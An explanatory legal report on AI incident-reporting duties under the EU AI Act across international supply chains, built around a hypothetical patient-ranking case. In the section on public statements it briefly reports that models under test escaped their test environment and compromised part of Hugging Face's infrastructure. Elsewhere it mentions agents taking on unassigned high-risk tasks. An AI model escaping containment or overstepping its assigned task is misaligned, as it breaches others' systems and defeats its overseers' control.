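# Who must report an AI incident when the supply chain crosses borders

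## The supply chain and the parts of a reporting duty

An AI incident reporting duty is a legal obligation to tell an authority that an AI system has caused harm or, under some laws, has come close to causing it. Aviation, nuclear power and the drug industry have long had incident reporting, but in AI it is recent. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found that by July 2025 only China and the European Union had adopted a reporting mandate for general-purpose AI. General-purpose AI models can do a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build them into their products. California and New York have since passed their own laws, which Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compare with the European one in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*.

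The European rules are in the AI Act, a 2024 regulation that the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) amended in July 2026. The Act also binds companies based outside the EU if they sell AI systems in the EU or if someone in the EU uses their systems' output.

Many AI products depend on more than one company to build, sell and monitor them, which makes a reporting duty harder to apply. When those companies are in different countries, it is often unclear which of them must report an incident and to whom, and the one that must report may never have heard of the harm.

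### The links of the chain

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) treats the supply chain as a network of users and the organisations that develop and deploy AI products. "Upstream" means closer to the start of a path through the network, and "downstream" means closer to its end. These terms do not always fit, because a path can loop back. For example, a hospital may send corrections to the company whose software it uses, and that company may pass them on for training, so nobody in the loop is clearly upstream.

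In a hypothetical case, a company in California trains a general-purpose model, and a company in India adapts it into software that ranks emergency patients. A hospital in Germany uses the software. It ranks one patient wrongly, and the patient dies.

The Californian company is the developer and the Indian company is the adapter. The hospital is the deployer, the AI Act's term for an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, and the patient is an affected person. The Act's "provider" is whoever develops a system or model, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. There may also be other companies between the Indian company and the hospital. Under the Act's current wording, available in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an importer is someone in the EU who places on the market a system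 that bears the name or trademark of a company outside the EU. A distributor is anyone else in the chain, apart from the provider, who makes the system available. The main duty to report falls on the provider, so it matters which company that is.

Each link sees and controls a different part of what happens.

| Link | What it can usually see | What it can usually change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, its own tests, and traffic to the model if the model runs on its servers | The model and the terms of access to it |
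| Adapter | Its own fine-tuning data, the product's design, faults that customers pass on | The product, its instructions and its updates |
| Importer or distributor | Paperwork and customers' complaints | Whether the product stays on sale |
| Deployer | The patients, the staff's decisions and the outcome | How staff use the rankings, and whether they use them at all |
| Affected person | The harm, though often not the AI system's part in it | Almost nothing |

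Harm can also come from effects that run across several components and that no party broadly sees or controls, as *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) describes for AI supply chains in general. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the organisation at the end of the chain may be unaware of risks that others built in. Suppliers may withhold what they know, most likely for commercial confidentiality. A supplier may not realise that it has created a risk. Or the risk may arise from the interaction between two suppliers' technologies and not show until the system is in use. The hospital might not even know whose model is inside its software, since participants in AI supply chains often disclose little about what they depend on, according to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025).

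Faults are also hard to notice. In ordinary software a mismatched part usually produces an error message, but an AI system tends to keep running and return plausible results. A wrong ranking of an emergency patient, for example, would look much the same on the screen as a right one. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) illustrates the problem with a system that looks up documents before it answers, and whose answers get worse. The index of documents, a safety filter and the system's standing instructions had all changed independently within the same two weeks, and current infrastructure cannot trace the decline to one of them.

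People remain an important source of incident reports. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The share is probably much higher for harm on a hospital ward, because cloud operators have strong reasons to monitor their own services closely, while harm on a ward leaves no obvious trace in a developer's logs.

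### The five parts of a reporting duty

A reporting duty has five parts, whichever law it comes from. The duty-holder is the company or body that must file the report. The trigger is the event that creates the duty. The addressee is the authority that must receive the report, and the period is the time the duty-holder has to send it. The consequence is what happens to the duty-holder if it reports and if it does not.

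Article 73 of the AI Act, for example, covers high-risk systems, which are AI systems in certain uses that the Act lists or in certain regulated products. The duty-holder is the provider, and the trigger is a "serious incident". The addressee is normally the market surveillance authority (the national body that supervises products) in the member state where the incident occurred. The period in ordinary cases is at most 15 days from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. After reporting, the provider must investigate and take corrective action, and the authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report.

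The penalty for failing to report is less clear. It may vary from country to country, because member states set the penalties for breaches of the Act, and the Act's own list of provisions that carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover does not include Article 73.

Wei and Heim compare reporting systems in nine US industries on seven dimensions, including the policy goal, whether reporting is voluntary, and who may learn the reporter's identity. Those are choices for whoever designs a system, so a company that has just heard of a death needs the five parts above instead.

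The duty fails if any one part is missing, however clear the other four are. The Danish newspaper B.T. reported on 6 August 2026 that Denmark had not yet appointed a national supervisor for the AI rules (*EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler*). Suppose that Article 73 applied in full and a patient died in a Danish hospital while there was still no supervisor. The provider would know that it had to report, what to report and by when, but no office would exist to take the report. No authority would investigate or warn other hospitals with the same software.

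Other member states were late too, not only Denmark. By March 2026 only eight had notified the Commission of their single point of contact for market surveillance, which was due by August 2025, according to 高 (Gao Ya, 2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The European Parliament and Council acknowledge the delay in the recitals of the amending regulation. It has done limited practical damage so far, because the rules for high-risk systems apply only from December 2027, or from August 2028 for systems inside regulated products. Germany, where the patient in the invented case dies, is further along. A national law in force since 29 July 2026 gives the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, a central role in market surveillance, according to DZ-CP's *Neues KI-Gesetz schafft klare Zuständigkeiten*.

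### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident involving an AI system, or a malfunction of one, that leads, "directly or indirectly", to any of four classes of harm. The July 2026 amendments did not change this definition. In its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), the European Commission, the EU's executive, explained how it would interpret each class.

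| Class of harm | The Commission's draft reading |
|---|---|
| (a) A person's death, or serious harm to someone's health | Serious harm can include life-threatening illness or injury, temporary or permanent impairment of the body, and a condition that puts someone in hospital or keeps them there longer |
| (b) Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Serious if, for example, it may put lives in imminent danger; signs of irreversibility include the need to rebuild physical plant and the permanent loss of essential records |
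| (c) Breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights | Only breaches that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale, such as a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender |
| (d) Serious harm to property or the environment | Property that no longer serves its purpose, with damage above 5% of the purchase price; for the environment, the extent, duration and reversibility of the damage count |

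The Act does not define "incident" on its own. The Commission's examples are misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour, so a small technical fault can count as a serious incident if it leads to grave harm. Sidhu and colleagues point out that near misses, which could have caused reportable harm but did not, fall outside the definition of a serious incident. If a nurse had noticed the wrong ranking in time and the patient had come to no harm, there would have been no serious incident.

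The Commission's reading of class (c) is open to argument. The Act uses the word "serious" in the other three classes but not in this one. The Commission in effect adds it, because authorities would otherwise receive reports that call for no action. Yet one of its examples of indirect harm is a single person who loses a loan because a credit scoring system wrongly flagged them as unreliable. That case seems unlikely to pass a large-scale test.

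The European Commission proposes a but-for test for "directly or indirectly", under which an incident is a cause if, without it, the harm in its concrete form would not have occurred, or would probably not have occurred. An incident can cause harm through a person's actions. In one of the Commission's examples, an AI system classes a patient as low risk, and the doctor then misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to find. This matters for ranking software, which can do harm only through what staff do with its output. The test is not met if the patient would have died at the same hour under any ranking. Under Article 73, the provider must act even if a causal link is only reasonably likely.

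The draft would also limit causation to cases where the deployer uses the system for its intended purpose or misuses it in a reasonably foreseeable way. It would exclude incidents due to users' unexpected errors. A provider could therefore argue that the hospital's staff caused the death by using the rankings in a way nobody could have foreseen.

### Why authorities want reports, and what a report is not

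The European Commission gives four aims for Article 73: early warning of harmful patterns, accountability of providers, timely corrective measures and public trust. Early warning is the most persuasive. Tests before release do not catch everything, and Wei and Heim note that some capabilities of large models may emerge only after deployment. An authority that receives reports of deaths from ten hospitals can see that the same software was in use each time, a pattern that no hospital could see from a single death.

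Early warning and accountability can conflict, though. Wei and Heim observe that reporting systems rarely pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals often require opposite designs. A company that expects a fine has less reason to report voluntarily. The AI Act makes reporting mandatory but uses one report for both goals, so a company still has some incentive to doubt that the reporting duty has been triggered.

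Reporting is nevertheless distinct from liability. A reporting duty determines whether an authority must be told of an event, while liability determines who must pay for the harm or face punishment for it. A company may have to report a death for which no court ever holds it responsible, and it may have to pay damages even if it reported an incident on the first day. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the Commission's reporting template for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most powerful models, makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That will not remove every worry, because a report puts a date and a description of events on file, and a claimant's lawyers may well ask for it.

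Telling the victims is separate from reporting to an authority. Article 73 requires a report to an authority but does not require anyone to inform the patient's family. EU data protection law has one duty to tell the authority about a data breach and another to tell the people affected when the risk to them is high.

Public incident databases do not depend on a legal duty to report. The AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository accept submissions from the public, while the incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, searches news reports. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). The rise may partly reflect greater attention from contributors. Most of the top contributors come from civil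 society, according to Wei and Heim. The database also accepts alleged harm and near misses, so its totals do not measure the number of serious incidents under the AI Act.

A company's public statement does not replace a report either. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) notes that OpenAI published an account of the events and also disclosed them to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. Only the disclosure to the AI Office could count towards a legal duty to report.

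## Which company the AI Act treats as the provider

The provider must file most of the reports the AI Act requires, and the role can pass from one company to another without either noticing. In the hospital case, the Indian company is initially the provider of the ranking software, and the Californian company is normally the provider of the model inside it. A new logo, retraining or a new use for the product could make a different company the provider.

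### Which companies the Act covers

Article 2 covers any provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, or puts a system into service in the EU, wherever the provider is based. In Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, "placing on the market" means making something available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. "Putting into service" means supplying a system directly to a deployer for first use, or for the supplier's own use. The Indian company does at least one of these when it sells its software to a German hospital.

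Article 2 also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if someone in the EU uses their system's output. Suppose the German hospital sends scans to a radiology firm in India, which runs them through another company's software and emails back a ranking of urgent cases. Nobody has sold any software in Europe, but a German doctor acts on the ranking. Under the Act, the radiology firm is a deployer and the software company is a provider, although the software company might not know that anyone in Germany relied on its product.

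The Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, or to those that exist only for scientific research. For AI in products such as cars and aircraft, only a few of the Act's articles apply, and these do not include Article 25, which moves the provider role, or Article 73. The July 2026 amendments may also narrow the rules for other regulated products. The European Parliament and Council told the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where product law already protects people at least as well as the Act, so that certain requirements can be limited there. The provisions that the Commission may limit include Articles 22 to 25 but not Article 73, so parts of what follows may not apply to some medical devices.

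### Who starts out as the provider

The Act defines the provider by the name on the product, so a company that commissions software and sells it under its own brand is the provider, not the contractor that wrote the code. A hospital that builds its own ranking tool and uses it on its own wards is both provider and deployer, so it would have to file the report itself after a death.

Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. This gives providers a reason to describe their products cautiously, but the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would limit how far caution helps. If a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently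 exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. A ban in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote the banned use. For example, if a company sold a general chatbot to hospitals with a brochure showing a nurse using it to sort emergency patients, it would probably be the provider of a high-risk system even if its contract prohibited that use.

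### How another company becomes the provider

Under Article 25(1), a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service;
- makes a substantial modification to such a system, which remains high-risk;
- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

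Rebranding is the simplest way to become the provider. A German reseller that sells the Indian company's software as its own becomes the provider without changing the code, and it may have no engineers who could investigate a fault. Article 25(1) lets the two companies allocate the obligations differently by contract, but only in the case of rebranding. The hospital cannot tell from the name on the screen who must report, because a contract it has never seen may leave the obligations with the Indian company.

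A substantial modification is harder to recognise. Before a high-risk system goes on sale, a conformity assessment checks that it meets the Act's requirements. A later change is substantial if it was not foreseen or planned in that assessment and if it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the purpose that the provider had assessed. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. Its personnel department then uses the software to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance and performance data, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. These changes are likely to be substantial, which would make the retailer the provider.

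Schnurr's variants of the case are less clear. The retailer might use the unchanged software for all its vacancies, or retrain it on the last twelve months of applications, which could slightly change how accurate it is for different demographic groups. It might also adjust the scoring weights through a settings page that the vendor supplied, which can change who gets an interview without changing the code or training data. Whether the retailer becomes the provider depends largely on which changes the vendor's assessment anticipated. A vendor whose assessment covers more changes remains the provider more often, and fewer of its customers become providers.

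A change to one system can also affect another without changing who the provider of either system is. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one vendor's system to estimate patients' risk before surgery and another vendor's system to raise the alarm if they deteriorate afterwards. The alarm system sets looser thresholds for patients whom the risk system rates as low-risk. The first vendor then recalibrates its risk scores in an update it had planned for in its assessment, so the update is unlikely to be a substantial modification. The alarm system may still perform worse, even though nobody has changed it. If it then missed a dying patient, each vendor would remain the provider of its own system and could blame the other's.

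The third event, a change of purpose, matters most for general-purpose systems. A company that builds a recruitment tool on a general chatbot by prompting it to rank CVs becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though it has not altered the chatbot technically. The outcome is less clear if the company merely gives all its employees a general assistant and some personnel staff start using it to compare candidates. Agents, which plan and act with little supervision, are a harder case still. Schnurr points out that an agent with access to a company's files might take on a high-risk task that nobody assigned to it. Article 25(1) assumes that a company changed the system's purpose, but in this case none did.

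A low threshold would turn many ordinary deployers into providers, with the paperwork that role brings, and Schnurr argues that this would defeat the Act's aim of matching duties to risk. He recommends that routine updates should generally not count as substantial, and suggests that the AI Office could consider checking periodically whether many small updates have added up to a substantial one. He wrote for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, in a series that had support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, all of which would benefit from a high threshold for updates. For incident reporting alone, the advantage of a low threshold is that a deployer that becomes the provider is usually the organisation that saw the harm, but a hospital or retailer can rarely investigate the inner workings of software it bought.

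The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. Until they appear, companies have to judge the unclear cases themselves.

### What happens to the original provider

When one of the three events occurs, the original provider stops being the provider of "that specific AI system" under Article 25(2). It must still give the new provider information and technical access, but it no longer has a provider's duty to report incidents with that system.

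The words "that specific" limit the change of provider to the modified copy. Suppose fifty hospitals use the Indian company's software and one of them substantially modifies its copy. The Indian company remains the provider for the other forty-nine, and the fiftieth hospital becomes the provider of its own version. If a fault in the original code then caused deaths in several hospitals, the Indian company would have to report those at the forty-nine, and the modifying hospital would have to report its own. An authority would need to connect the two sets of reports to see the common cause.

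The Indian company might also not know that its role had ended. Schnurr notes that the Act does not appear to require a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider. A provider with many customers may have no practical way of finding out. The hospital might not realise that changing the settings had made it a provider, and in the worst case each would expect the other to report.

Under the last sentence of Article 25(2), "this paragraph" does not apply where the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Read literally, this would also set aside the rule that ends the original provider's role, so a company that had forbidden the change would remain a provider alongside the company that made it. It would be odd to treat a company more strictly because it had forbidden the change. The rest of the sentence mentions only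 the duty to cooperate and hand over documents, so the better reading is probably that the ban removes only that duty.

Article 25(3) sets a separate rule for AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. If a lift manufacturer builds another company's AI safety system into its lifts and sells the lifts under its own name, the manufacturer is the provider of the AI system.

### Models have separate rules

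The Act distinguishes a model from the system built on it, and each has a provider. In the hospital case, the Indian company is responsible for the ranking software. If the underlying model carries systemic risk, its provider must separately report serious incidents to the AI Office. The events in Article 25(1) concern only systems, and the Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes its provider.

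The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain who counts as the provider in cases the AI Act does not settle. They are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The host of an online repository does not become a model's provider when someone else uploads the model there. If a consortium commissions a model, the consortium's coordinator is usually the provider.

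The guidelines also cover a model that reaches the EU only inside another company's product. Suppose the Californian company supplied its model to the Indian company in India and never dealt with Europe. Once the Indian company sells its software to the German hospital, the Commission considers the model to be on the EU market too, with the Californian company as its provider. This does not apply if the developer has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use inside other companies' products. If the Californian company had done so, the Indian company would be the provider of both the software and the model. It could then have to file reports on a systemic-risk model that it did not train and might not be able to inspect.

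### When modifying a model makes a company its provider

The European Commission considers that a company becomes the provider of a modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It uses training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, as an indicator. The company is likely to be a provider if its modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

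For many large language models, the Commission accepts the approximation

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that the model trains on. Suppose that the Californian model has 100 billion parameters and trained on 20 trillion tokens. Its compute is then 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above 10²⁵, so the Act presumes that it carries systemic risk. A third of the total is 4 × 10²⁴.

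Suppose the Indian company fine-tunes the model on 100,000 emergency records of 500 tokens each and goes through them three times. Training on these 150 million tokens takes 9 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than 1/40,000 of the threshold. To cross the threshold, the company would have to train the whole model on more than about 6.7 trillion tokens.

If an adapter doesn't know how much compute the developer used and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold. For a systemic-risk model, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations (about 3.3 × 10²⁴). For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10²³, the level above which the Commission generally regards a model that generates language as general-purpose.

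| Further training of the example model | Compute | Share of the original | Above a third of the original? | Above the fixed threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million tokens | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 0.00075% | No | No |
| 6 trillion tokens | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 30% | No | Yes |
| 8 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 40% | Yes | Yes |

With 6 trillion tokens, the adapter stays below the threshold if the developer has disclosed its compute figures, but becomes a provider if the developer has not and the adapter cannot estimate them. The gap between the fixed threshold used when the figures are unknown and the threshold based on actual compute widens with larger models. For an original that took 10²⁶ operations, the fixed threshold is a tenth of the actual one. The Commission allows estimates a 30% margin of error, which is enough to put the 6-trillion-token case on either side of the line. For systemic-risk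 models, companies must also count the compute they use to generate private training data, including data they later discard.

Few companies that adapt a model will come near these figures. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances", and the 2025 guidelines say that few modifications may currently meet the test. The FAQ presents the one-third figure as the rule, while the guidelines treat it only as an indicator of significant change. The difference could matter for a fine-tune that removes a model's safeguards, which might use very little compute and still increase the systemic risk considerably. The company responsible could be a provider under the guidelines' underlying criterion, but not under the compute test alone.

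A company whose changes to a systemic-risk model meet the test takes on the duties for systemic-risk models, including incident reporting, because the Commission presumes that the modified model carries systemic risk too. If the company modifies any other general-purpose model enough to meet the test, its duties cover only the modification. The original developer remains a provider, which it would not under Article 25(2). Both companies may have to comply with the rules on general-purpose models, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

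It can also be unclear who modified a model. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model through an online interface while its weights (its trained parameters) stay on the developer's servers. The Commission thinks control of the weights may be important in such cases, which suggests that the developer would count as the modifier. Either way, the Indian company remains the provider of the ranking software, even if it never fine-tunes the model.

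### Representatives, importers and distributors

A provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU by written mandate before it makes a high-risk system available there. Article 22 lists the tasks the mandate must cover. The representative checks that the required documents exist, keeps them for ten years, gives authorities information and system logs on request, and cooperates with any action they take. The list does not include filing incident reports. The provider can add that task to the mandate, and an Indian company with no staff in Germany might well want to, but the law does not require it.

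The authorities may still learn about an incident from the representative. If it has reason to consider that the provider is breaching its obligations, it must end its mandate and immediately tell the market surveillance authority why. If the Indian company refused to report a death, its representative would have to resign and give the authority its reasons. This may not happen often, because the provider pays the representative and may not tell it about the death.

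Importers and distributors do not have to file the provider's report under Article 73 either, but they have duties to warn. Before sale, an importer must check that the provider has done its assessment and appointed a representative. If the system presents a risk, the importer must inform the provider, the representative and the market surveillance authorities. This duty appears among the checks before sale, so it is less clear how far it applies to a risk that emerges later. The distributor's duty explicitly covers systems it has already supplied. If one presents a risk, the distributor must immediately inform the provider or importer and the authorities.

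These duties depend on risk and can apply even if nobody has been harmed. If a distributor learns that a nurse caught a wrong ranking in time, it may have to warn the authority, even though the provider has no serious incident to report. However, distributors will often learn of such events only from customers. The Act requires deployers to inform the importer or distributor of serious incidents, after informing the provider, but not of every near miss. There may also be no importer or distributor if the hospital buys directly from India.

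### Open-weight models from developers outside the EU

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Its developer may have no office in the EU, no contract with the model's users and no list of them.

For models without systemic risk, the Act accepts much of this. A developer outside the EU does not need an authorised representative if it publishes the model's weights, architecture and information on use, and releases the model under a free and open-source licence that lets people access, use, modify and redistribute it. The European Commission would refuse the exemption if the licence allowed only research use, for example, or required companies to obtain further permission once they passed a certain number of users. A licence that barred use in the EU would probably not qualify either.

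The exemption has little effect on incident reporting, because the Act's duty to report serious incidents with models applies only to models with systemic risk. Developers of open-weight models with systemic risk are not exempt, so they must both appoint a representative and report. If a developer ignored both duties, the AI Office would have nobody inside the EU to contact about the model and would have to pursue a company abroad that may have no European business to lose.

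The provider of a high-risk system must report incidents even if another company developed the underlying model. If a German hospital downloads an open-weight model from China and builds its own tool for ranking patients, the hospital is the provider of that tool and must report a death that the tool caused. A company that builds such a tool and gives it away as open source has the same duty, because the exemption for open-source systems in Article 2 does not cover high-risk systems.

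### Changes and the provider that results

The table shows how these rules apply to the hospital case and to some of the other examples. Except where stated, the Californian developer is assumed not to have excluded the EU.

| What happens | Provider of the system | Provider of the model |
|---|---|---|
| The German hospital uses the software as sold | Indian company | Californian company |
| A German reseller puts its own name on the software | Reseller, unless a contract allocates the obligations otherwise | Californian company |
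| The hospital retrains the software within limits that the original assessment foresaw | Indian company | Californian company |
| The hospital makes an unforeseen change that affects compliance | Hospital, for its own version | Californian company |
| A company turns a general chatbot into a recruitment tool | That company | The chatbot's model provider |
| Staff use a general assistant to compare job candidates, without a decision by their employer | Unsettled | The assistant's model provider |
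| A lift manufacturer sells lifts with another company's AI safety component under its own name | Lift manufacturer | No change |
| The Indian company fine-tunes the model on 150 million tokens | Indian company | Californian company |
| The Indian company trains the model on a further 8 trillion tokens | Indian company | Indian company for the modified model, Californian company for the original |
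| The Californian company clearly excludes the EU, and the Indian company sells there anyway | Indian company | Indian company |
| The hospital builds its own tool on an open-weight model from China | Hospital | Chinese developer |

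## Reports on high-risk systems

Article 73 of the AI Act sets out what the provider of a high-risk system must do after a serious incident. The Act lists software that sorts emergency patients as a high-risk use, so Article 73 covers the death in the German hospital unless the software is also a medical device. In that case, Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, and the death falls under medical device law. Even if the software is not a medical device, Article 73 will probably not bind the Indian company before December 2027, because of the July 2026 amendments.

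### How soon the provider must report

The provider must report immediately once it has established that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. After a death, suspicion is enough. There are also outer limits, which depend on the kind of incident. The European Commission's *Article 73*, an online edition of the amended article, contains these:

| Incident | Latest time for the report, counted from awareness |
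|---|---|
| Serious incident in general | 15 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days |

The provider may not simply wait for these limits to run out. If the Indian company concludes on the third day that a wrong ranking probably contributed to the death, it must report that day. It may send an incomplete report and complete it later. In its draft guidance on Article 73, the European Commission likewise says that the provider should send an initial report if nobody can tell after two days whether a disruption to infrastructure is irreversible.

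A "widespread infringement" is a breach of EU law that harms collective interests, such as public health, of people in several member states. The Commission's draft would apply the two-day limit only if the breach is also a serious incident. Under one branch of the definition, the breach must affect people in at least two member states, not counting the state where it originated or where the provider or its authorised representative is based. If the Indian company's representative is in Ireland, a fault that harms patients in Germany and France could be a widespread infringement, but the same fault in Germany and Ireland would not qualify under this branch, because Ireland does not count. The other branch covers harm that one operator causes in at least three member states at the same time.

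A provider will seldom know within two days how many countries a fault has affected. If a widespread infringement causes a death, the provider may face two reporting deadlines. The Act does not specify which applies, so a careful company would meet the shorter one.

### Whose knowledge starts the clock

The limits run from the day on which "the provider or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. Suppose the hospital realises on 1 March that a wrong ranking led to the death, but tells the Indian company only on 9 March. The company has until 19 March to report if the limit runs from its own awareness, but only until 11 March if it runs from the hospital's. In the second case, if the hospital had waited until 15 March to tell the company, the deadline would have passed before the company heard of the death.

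The wording supports the later date. The time limits refer to "the provider or, where applicable, the deployer", and the rule on incomplete reports uses the same phrase for who may submit one. In that rule, "the deployer" must mean one that files the report itself, which deployers do only when they cannot reach the provider. If the phrase has the same meaning in the time limits, they run from when whoever has to file becomes aware of the incident. Where the Commission's draft sets out the provider's duties, it counts all three limits from the provider's awareness, which fits this interpretation.

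There is also some support for the earlier date. The draft's discussion of infrastructure counts the two days from when the "provider/deployer" became aware. The rule on deaths also refers to a causal link that "the provider or the deployer" has established, without the words "where applicable". Authorities would receive reports sooner if the deadline ran from when the hospital became aware. However, the Indian company could then break the law because a hospital stayed silent, and it may have no means of detecting that silence. The provider's own knowledge is probably the right test, but a provider can reduce its legal risk by requiring customers to report within a day and by sending an incomplete report as soon as it hears from them.

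Neither the Act nor the draft defines awareness. It plausibly begins when the company knows of both the harm and the system's possible part in it, so a hospital that knows only that a patient has died would not yet be aware of a serious incident. A company might argue that, because a serious incident is by definition one that leads to harm, it was not aware of one until it had confirmed the cause. That reading is less plausible because the provider must report immediately once a causal link is reasonably likely, which would leave the outer limits with almost no purpose if awareness began only at confirmation.

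### What the deployer must do

Under Article 26(5), a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the relevant market surveillance authorities. The European Commission would interpret "immediately" as within 24 hours. The German authority should therefore hear from the hospital even if the Indian company never reports. This safeguard is important when the provider is abroad, but it works only if the hospital's staff recognise that the software played a part in the death.

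If the hospital cannot reach the provider, Article 73 applies to the hospital "mutatis mutandis", meaning with the necessary changes. The Commission's draft would treat a provider as unreachable if it does not answer within 24 hours. The draft does not settle whether an automatic reply counts as an answer, or what happens if the provider answers on the third day, after the hospital has begun to act.

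The hospital would then have to file the report, investigate and take corrective action. It can stop using the software, keep its own records and interview the staff who saw the ranking. It probably cannot examine a program that runs on servers in India, and the draft does not explain how far the hospital's duty to investigate would extend.

The 24-hour periods can also use up the two-day limit before a deployer knows that it must report. A deployer that takes a full day to contact the provider and then waits a full day for an answer would have to prepare its own report while it waits.

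### The investigation and the evidence

After reporting an incident, the provider must start investigating without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must also cooperate with the authorities, and the Commission's draft would require it to respond to them within 24 hours. A company in India with no staff in Europe would probably need someone on call who can answer a German authority's questions.

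The provider must inform the authorities before investigating in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The European Commission's draft interprets this broadly, giving as examples software updates, new hardware and changed settings in the components involved, as well as overwriting training data, switching off monitoring tools and modifying log files.

This rule can conflict with the duty to correct the fault. If the ranking software is putting other patients at risk, the Indian company should repair it quickly, but the repair may destroy the version that caused the death. Under the Act, the company must inform the authorities before the change but does not need their permission, so it can send a notice and install the repair the same day. Keeping a copy of the old version would also help.

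A copy of the ranking software may not be enough if the underlying model runs on the Californian company's servers. That company could replace the model a week after the death without knowing that anyone had died. Article 73 would not prohibit this, because its ban binds only the provider of the system. Article 25(4) requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the Indian company needs to comply with the Act. The agreement could require the Californian company to keep old versions of the model, but Article 25(4) does not mention this.

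The authority has seven days from receiving the provider's report to take appropriate measures. The report may be incomplete, so the authority may have to decide before it knows the cause. It can use the measures available under EU market surveillance law, such as ordering a company to withdraw or recall a dangerous product. As Article 73 is worded, a message from the hospital does not start the seven days unless the hospital is filing in the provider's place. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the national bodies that protect those rights. It must notify the Commission in every case.

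### Which country receives the report

In the hospital case, the member state "where that incident occurred" is Germany, where the hospital used the software and the patient died.

The rule is harder to apply when events take place in more than one country. Suppose the hospital sends the patient home to Austria because of a wrong ranking, and she dies there a week later. The Act does not specify whether the incident occurred where the software failed, where the doctor relied on it or where the patient died. The Commission's draft provides only a fallback, which is to use the deployer's place of business if the provider does not know the exact location. That would place the incident in Germany, but the fallback does not strictly apply here, because the provider knows where each event took place. Reporting to both countries would be safest.

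If the same fault kills patients in Germany, France and Italy, the Indian company has to report in all three countries. Article 73 does not let it file with a single lead authority instead. Each authority would have seven days to act, and they could reach different decisions about the same software.

Article 73 probably does not require a provider to report a serious incident that happens outside the EU. It covers "any serious incident", but it names no authority to receive a report of one elsewhere. If the software is on sale in Germany and a patient dies in a hospital in Brazil, the death could still be a warning for German hospitals that use the same version. Article 20 partly fills this gap by requiring a provider that learns its system presents a risk to investigate and inform the authorities. However, the company itself must judge that a death in Brazil reveals a risk in Germany.

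Systems that nobody has marketed in the EU present the opposite problem. In the earlier example of the Indian radiology firm that sends rankings of scans to a German hospital, the Act covers the maker of the firm's software. But Article 73 applies to providers of systems "placed on the Union market", and this software was not. Read literally, the article would not require the software's maker to report the death of a German patient. A court might extend the duty to the maker, since the Act covers such companies to stop them from avoiding its rules by working from abroad. Article 26(5) has no such limit, so the radiology firm, as the deployer, would have to inform the maker and the German authority.

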